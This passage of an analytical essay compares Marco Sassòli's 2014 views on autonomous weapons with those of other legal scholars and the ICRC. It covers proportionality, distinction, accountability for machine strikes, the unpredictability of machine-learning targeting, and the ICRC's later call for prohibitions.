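The interim limit that Sassòli proposed in 2014 avoids this difficulty. It would confine autonomous weapons to situations that need no proportionality assessment, so nobody would have to give the machine a target's military value.

Anderson and Waxman expected many early systems to operate in similarly undemanding settings. Some would fight only other machines, as missile defenses do, and others would operate where there are few or no civilians, such as against a submarine. They thought responsible armies would program these systems with hard rules. A weapon might have to hold fire, or ask a human, whenever it detected a person within a set distance of the target. Following such a rule doesn't require weighing civilian lives against military advantage. The rule would also have prevented the attack beside the farmhouse, if the aircraft could detect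 the people indoors.

These settings only partly overlap with Sassòli's. He would have allowed attacks on enemy soldiers if the machine could recognize surrender, whereas a missile defense attacks only objects. But an interceptor that destroys a rocket above a town may drop debris on the people below. That calls for a proportionality assessment, so this use falls outside his limit. He was also advising states on what would be wise, while Anderson and Waxman were largely predicting what armies would build.

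According to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025), armies were still mostly keeping to such settings. They generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of the weapons operated where there were no civilians or where barriers kept civilians out, and people supervised almost all of them in real time. The ICRC warned that armies were using them against more kinds of targets and in more situations, for example with loitering munitions, which wait in the air for a target.

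### The ICRC's case for human assessment

In the same paper, the ICRC argued that IHL requires humans to determine whether an attack is lawful in its particular circumstances, though machines may carry out technical tasks. But people who activate an autonomous weapon do not choose the specific target, and probably do not know what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes.

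The user of the tank-hunting aircraft would have to consider every tank it might find, beside any house, at any time up to the twelfth hour. The ICRC concluded that users can assess this only under strict limits on where and for how long the weapon operates and how many strikes it makes, and it wanted them to keep the weapons away from civilians. Sassòli would update the machine's information as the war changes, whereas the ICRC wants missions so short and simple that little can change during them.

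Schmitt and Thurnher could accept much of this, since they also considered the launch decisive. But the ICRC added that instructions issued before an attack are not enough on their own, because the duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed limit in a weapon that nobody can recall.

The ICRC disagrees with Sassòli more directly. It stated that deciding who is a combatant and what is a military objective requires "context-specific and values-based assessments" that nobody can reduce entirely to a formula. One of its examples is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects him from attack if he wants personal gain, but if he is helping the enemy, soldiers may attack him while he does so, even though a sensor might register the same movements in both cases.

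The example shows that context matters, which Sassòli accepted, but not that the answer depends on anyone's values. A soldier who watches the thief lacks a piece of information, just as the machine does. Heller also points out that earlier ICRC guidance on civilians who join the fighting is based on the objective purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind. The ICRC has a stronger case against Sassòli on proportionality, where someone has to decide how much harm is too much.

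Better machines would not fully answer the ICRC's argument. If the law places these duties on human beings, a machine with excellent judgment does not relieve the commander of them. Sassòli agreed that the rules bind only humans, but he thought the planners could be far from the attack in time and space, as long as they set the parameters, made sure that the machine complied with them and gave it the information needed to apply them. Additional Protocol I places several duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but this phrase does not settle how long before the strike they may decide.

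The ICRC (2026) has since repeated that compliance is especially difficult in attacks on people, whose status can change rapidly before a strike. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons against objections based on distinction, arguing that critics misunderstand the principle and define the weapons too broadly.

### Whether humans do any better

Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, argued that proportionality requires complex, contextual judgment and that AI-run weapons would probably not apply it reliably in some settings. He thought a ban unlikely, so he proposed adjusting IHL. Schmitt and Thurnher described the judgment similarly but thought existing law could control the weapons. Martin's remedy is closer to Sassòli's, since both wanted states to work further on the rules before relying on them to govern machines.

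Heller, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, defended autonomous weapons but conceded that they would have difficulty assessing military advantage. He also doubted that numbers could solve the problem. Elliot Winter, another legal scholar, had suggested measuring both civilian harm and military advantage in lives, by comparing the civilians an attack would kill with the people it would save. Heller objected that such conversions depend on values. For example, an attacker may have to compare the loss of vital civilian infrastructure with the destruction of one tank and its four soldiers. Heller also cited Jarna Petman, who rejected any fixed rate such as three civilians per tank. These objections count against Sassòli's formula, and against Schmitt and Thurnher's fixed limit if an army treats the number as more than a rough safeguard.

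Heller's main reply is that human soldiers are no better at the task. A cruise missile can take up to fifteen minutes to reach its target, and civilians may arrive in the meantime. Soldiers on the ground must decide quickly amid confusion. He quotes Anderson and colleagues, who wrote in 2014 that many military lawyers questioned whether soldiers could truly apply the test.

This is a fair answer to anyone who compares machines with an ideal commander, but it does not show that machines would do as well as real commanders. Evidence that people judge badly under stress does not measure how a machine would judge the same attack. The cruise missile is also a doubtful example for Heller to use, because an autonomous weapon that nobody can update has the same weakness for much longer than fifteen minutes.

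Heller is more persuasive about attacks that require little weighing of civilian lives against military advantage. If the target is as valuable as Osama bin Laden was, only massive civilian harm would be excessive, although a human must first decide that the target is that valuable. A very small drone that kills one enemy leader with a few grams of explosive may endanger nobody else. Greater precision would therefore reduce the number of attacks that require this weighing. A precise enough munition might have spared the family in the farmhouse, but the aircraft would still have destroyed a tank that no longer mattered, along with any crew inside.

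## Responsibility for an attack, and Sassòli's Red Cross background

A machine cannot stand trial, so people or governments have to answer for its attacks. The scholars who argued against Human Rights Watch agreed on this but differed on who should be responsible. Schmitt and Thurnher named mainly commanders and operators. Anderson and Waxman preferred to hold the state responsible. Sassòli thought states still had to clarify the responsibility of those who build and program the weapons.

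### Heyns's accountability vacuum

In his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns warned that autonomous weapons might be unacceptable because nobody could devise an adequate system of legal accountability for them. He developed the point in March 2014 at the ICRC's expert meeting in Geneva, where Sassòli also spoke.

In his summary in the ICRC report, Heyns granted that somebody always activates the weapon and that others design, make and buy it, and he called these people the "wider loop". If one of them maliciously programs a machine to cause a disaster, a court can convict that person. Heyns worried more about normal, authorized use, writing that "if everyone is responsible, no one is responsible." A commander could say that superiors had approved the weapon and that experts had assessed its risks. Each programmer might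 have written only part of the software, perhaps for civilian products as well, and judges might sympathize with all of them.

War crimes generally require intent and knowledge. Suppose an enemy soldier raises his hands to surrender and an autonomous gun shoots him because its software does not register the gesture. A human guard who saw the hands and fired would be a war criminal, but here no human saw them. Commanders can be liable for crimes they should have prevented, but Heyns pointed out that this doctrine covers the acts of human subordinates.

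Not every wrongful death caused by an autonomous weapon is evidence of a gap in the law, because an honest mistake by a person, like that of the USS Vincennes crew, is usually not a war crime either. The gap is limited to acts that would be crimes if a person committed them knowingly, but that a machine carries out without anyone knowing.

Schmitt and Thurnher would base responsibility on the decisions people made before the attack. They wrote that a fully autonomous system is "never entirely human-free", since someone must program its parameters and an operator must decide to use it in a particular battle. On this approach, a commander who knew that the gun could not recognize surrender, but still placed it where enemy soldiers were likely to give up, would have to answer for that choice. They called holding designers liable "spurious", unless the designers had built the system to commit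 war crimes.

This works if the commander knew the weapon's limits or should have known them. It works less well if the manufacturer's tests had wrongly shown that the gun could recognize surrender, because the commander then relied on reasonable information and the engineers were careless rather than malicious. Probably nobody has committed a war crime, which is the outcome Heyns feared.

Anderson and Waxman found that outcome less troubling. They argued that criminal trials are only one way to make armies obey the law, and that states have traditionally done more by taking responsibility for how their forces plan and fight. They also argued that insisting on an individual defendant could block machines that would reduce civilian harm. If the gun's attack broke IHL, the state that deployed it would be responsible and might owe compensation, even if no court could convict an engineer or a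 commander.

Heyns thought that state responsibility could play an important part, because states choose their weapons and must review them. But he observed that states had not often been held responsible for IHL violations. He also thought that punishing a person serves purposes, such as retribution, that holding a state responsible does not. Under Anderson and Waxman's answer, the victim's family could therefore claim against the state but would have no one to put on trial. Their answer also requires a government to be open about what its weapon did, and they had to urge the United States to be open in this way.

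In his summary for the meeting, Sassòli started from the premise that IHL binds only people, but he paid more attention to engineers than the Americans did. Engineers do much of their work in peacetime, when most of IHL does not apply, so he suggested that IHL should cover everything a state does that is intended to have effects in a war. Even without that extension, he argued, a state that uses a weapon programmed in peacetime to break the rules fails in its duty to take precautions as soon as the war starts.

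That reasoning applies to the state but not necessarily to the programmer. Sassòli conceded that criminal responsibility was "trickier", and the abstract of his article lists the accountability of producers and programmers among the matters he wanted clarified. A programmer may finish the code years before the war, and other people make many decisions before anyone is killed. A prosecutor would have to prove that the code caused the death and that the programmer had the necessary intent.

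Sassòli thus accepted part of Heyns's criticism in advance. This concession also weakens one of his arguments for the weapons, that it would be easier to make engineers follow the rules than soldiers, because engineers are harder to hold criminally responsible.

The problem remains unsolved. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) found that no one disputed that humans must retain responsibility, but that the policy debate had paid little attention to how to hold them responsible in practice. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller's defense of autonomous weapons, argues that lawyers must rethink the main pillars of accountability for war crimes because people and AI now share control over targeting. Otherwise, the accountability gap may become inevitable, or the wrong person may be held responsible,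 such as the last operator in the chain, who would be easy to blame.

### Predictable machines and opaque ones

Sassòli's view of responsibility depends on his assumption that people can always predict what the machine will do. If they cannot, he wrote, humans "cannot remain responsible" for its conduct. Heyns likewise said that accountability follows control. But Sassòli assumed that engineers could keep control, if necessary by limiting the machine's autonomy, whereas Heyns wanted states to have a legal duty to ensure meaningful human control over each attack.

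Darren Ansell of the University of Central Lancashire gave the ICRC meeting technical reasons to doubt the assumption. He said that safety-critical aircraft software always produces the same output from the same input, but many of the better techniques for recognizing objects and making plans were often unpredictable, and some used random processes. Regulators had no way to certify these techniques for functions such as weapons release.

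Heyns meant a different kind of surprise. Even a machine that reacts consistently may do something its makers did not expect, because nobody can foresee every situation on a battlefield. Engineers might know exactly how a gun responds to a person with both hands raised but never have considered a wounded man who can raise only one.

The ICRC (2021) combined the two concerns in its position paper of 12 May. It considered some unpredictability inherent in every autonomous weapon because the user does not choose the specific target. Machine learning adds to the unpredictability because the software derives its rules from examples, and even experts find it extremely difficult to explain how it reaches a result. Some systems might also change their targeting criteria during use. The ICRC argued that if the people responsible cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike, they can neither limit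 its effects nor explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person. It concluded that existing law prohibits such a weapon as indiscriminate by nature.

The lack of an explanation would also be a problem in court. Heyns had hoped that high-tech weapons would record every move and so give investigators better facts than they usually have after a firefight. But a recording might show only that the gun classified the surrendering soldier as a threat with 94 percent confidence. Investigators could not tell from that whether the engineers had been careless, the army had used the gun in unsuitable surroundings, or nobody was at fault.

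Schmitt and Thurnher dismissed fears that robots would "go rogue". This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a machine turning on its owners, but a weapon with opaque software can do great harm while still following that software. *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, the speech in which Maurer, the ICRC's president, presented its 2021 position, describes a weapon whose sensor reacts to civilian buses because they are shaped like army transports. The weapon starts striking all buses over a wide area, and the user cannot switch it off.

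Schmitt and Thurnher's legal framework covers some of these cases, since they too considered a weapon unlawful if nobody can control its effects. They differ from the ICRC mainly on how often autonomy will cause that problem.

Sassòli's suggestion of limiting the machine's autonomy is also still useful. Simple software that does not learn could confine an opaque weapon to a stretch of sea for one hour. Nobody could predict which ship it would attack, but a commander who knew that only enemy warships were there could take responsibility for any strike it might make. Such limits would help much less in a city, where almost any area that contains a target also contains civilians. Sassòli's reasoning therefore still applies to weapons that use machine learning, but his condition is likely to hold in fewer places.

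### Sassòli's years at the ICRC

Sassòli worked for the ICRC from 1985 to 1997. The ICRC's biography, *Marco Sassòli*, lists posts as deputy head of its legal division, head of its delegations in Jordan and Syria, and protection coordinator for the former Yugoslavia. The Henry Dunant Prize Foundation (2024), which gave him its field prize, confirms these dates and posts in *2024 – Marco Sassòli* and adds that he rejoined the ICRC during a sabbatical in 2011 as legal adviser to its delegation in Islamabad.

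François Bugnion, a former colleague, gave a fuller account in his speech for the award, *Hommage au professeur Marco Sassòli* (Fondation Prix Henry Dunant, 2024). Sassòli joined the ICRC as a legal adviser in January 1985 and stayed for twelve years and nine months. He soon began giving legal advice to the staff who ran its operations. He later spent eighteen months in Tel Aviv, a year in Amman and Damascus, and ten months in Sarajevo. While in Tel Aviv, he also visited prisons.

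Sassòli had therefore seen several conflicts at close range when he wrote in 2014 that his first feeling about autonomous weapons was hope. He explained that this was "perhaps" because he had met so many violations by human beings in real wars and never atrocities by robots, though he admitted in the same sentence that no such robots existed in those wars. His experience was good evidence of what people do in war but no evidence of how machines would perform.

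Any further link between Sassòli's career and his legal arguments is inference. In 1991 the Yugoslav government and Croatia disagreed about whether their war was international, and therefore about which rules applied. Sassòli and Bugnion helped draft an agreement that settled the applicable rules without settling that disagreement, and the parties signed it on 27 November after two days and nights of negotiation. This experience might well have led him to want states to agree in advance on how IHL applies to machines, but Anderson and Waxman, who argued from American interests, also wanted states to develop shared interpretations.

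Bugnion did connect Sassòli's fieldwork with his scholarship on a different subject, the law that applies to armed groups. Sassòli had met members of Palestinian organizations in Israeli prisons and later dealt with those organizations from Amman. According to Bugnion, this shaped his thinking about that law.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Sassòli cited, reached the same hopeful view of autonomous weapons without a Red Cross career. Arkin told the ICRC meeting that the existing level of human atrocities was unacceptable and that new technology must help to protect civilians. He also favored controls on how armies use the weapons over an outright ban.

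### The ICRC's move toward prohibition

The ICRC had not called for a ban when these scholars wrote. In a 2011 report, it asked states to consider the legal, ethical and societal issues carefully before developing or using autonomous weapons. Sassòli took his definition from that report. Schmitt and Thurnher cited the following page to support their claim that a ban was premature, and wrote that the ICRC "sagely" advised careful analysis before anyone drew conclusions about lawfulness. Like Sassòli, they built on the organization's work, using its study of customary law to identify many of the rules they applied.

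Schmitt and Thurnher used only the ICRC's caution about judging autonomous weapons, which suited their argument. The ICRC also urged caution about developing the weapons, which Schmitt and Thurnher wanted to keep as an option.

They also gave little weight to the Martens Clause, the appeal to humanity and public conscience, and regarded it as a safety net for rare cases. In its 2014 report the ICRC gave the clause more weight, asking whether humanity and public conscience permit a machine to decide, with little or no human control, who lives and who dies.

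Peter Asaro treated part of that question as empirical. He argued that if most people in the world feel that it is wrong for a machine to kill a person, states would have a strong basis for a new rule. He compared this with the ban on superfluous injury, since people widely felt that certain wounds were wrong before IHL explicitly prohibited them. The argument would require evidence of what people across the world think. Sassòli's summary does not mention the Martens Clause, and in that respect his approach resembled Schmitt and Thurnher's more than Asaro's.

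Government experts from 21 states attended the meeting, along with 13 independent experts. Sassòli was one of the independent experts and spoke for himself, so his optimism was not ICRC policy. From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on limits, but it left open whether these should be legally binding.

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, along with those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed effective human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use.

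The ICRC based its objection to unpredictable weapons largely on existing law. To support a ban on anti-personnel weapons, it added an ethical argument to its concern for civilians and for soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Maurer said most people could agree that an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies. Schmitt and Thurnher's narrow reading of the Martens Clause does not defeat this argument, because the ICRC was asking states for a new rule and did not need to show that the clause already outlawed every such weapon.

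In March 2026 the ICRC published an updated version of its October 2025 paper, calling for the same prohibitions. A new summary argues that some of the most effective weapons bans came before armies had widely developed and used the weapons. It cites the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration on certain exploding bullets and the later protocol on blinding lasers. This directly defends preemptive bans, but it only partly fits autonomous weapons, since the same summary says they are already used in current conflicts. The argument is more persuasive for anti-personnel systems, because in 2021 the ICRC knew of none in use except landmines.

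The paper does not cover the practical problem of holding people accountable and refers readers to SIPRI's study. It also sets the Martens Clause aside. Its case for new rules therefore does not depend on resolving Heyns's problem or on how broadly lawyers read the clause.

### Where Sassòli and the ICRC differ

Sassòli has returned to the subject since 2014. According to the University of Geneva's *International Humanitarian Law* (2024), the second edition of his textbook has a new section on meaningful human control, the standard that Heyns had wanted states to adopt. In an interview for the podcast *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he discussed how IHL constrains the development and use of these weapons. The episode notes list his 2014 article alongside the first edition of the textbook. There is no mention of a change of mind in those notes or the university's description, so the clearest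 comparison is between his 2014 position and the ICRC's recent ones.

Sassòli and the ICRC agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both hold that IHL binds people, not machines, and Sassòli's demand for predictability would exclude many of the weapons that the ICRC wants to prohibit as unpredictable. Their subjects differ somewhat, because Sassòli was writing about future machines that can learn or adapt, while the ICRC now includes any weapon that selects and strikes targets in response to its sensors, and calls mines unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

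Sassòli and the ICRC disagree most clearly about attacks on people. Sassòli's interim limit allowed attacks on enemy soldiers, provided the machine could recognize who was out of the fight. Maurer asked how injured soldiers would be spared with nobody there to recognize their condition. Sassòli treated this as a technical requirement that engineers might one day meet. The ICRC would keep its prohibition even if they did, because it also objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with a machine process.

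The ICRC also rejected the comparison between humans and machines that gave Sassòli hope. It argued that people use both autonomous and other weapons, so the comparison should be between people who use weapons against targets they choose and people who use autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. It concluded that autonomy makes the effects of an attack harder to foresee and limit.

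This corrects careless descriptions of robots as obeying the law, but it does not fully answer Sassòli, who was also concerned with fear, hatred and deliberate crime. A guard who shoots prisoners in revenge, for example, chooses his targets knowingly. Machines might reduce such crimes while increasing mistaken attacks, and neither Sassòli nor the ICRC offered figures to show which effect is larger.

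Maurer said that the ICRC's recommendations drew on its operational experience of armed conflicts, as well as on legal and technical analysis. Sassòli also connected his hope with what he had seen in war, which may explain why he was ready to consider an alternative to human soldiers. The ICRC, his former employer, drew on similar experience but asked states to prohibit machines that attack people.
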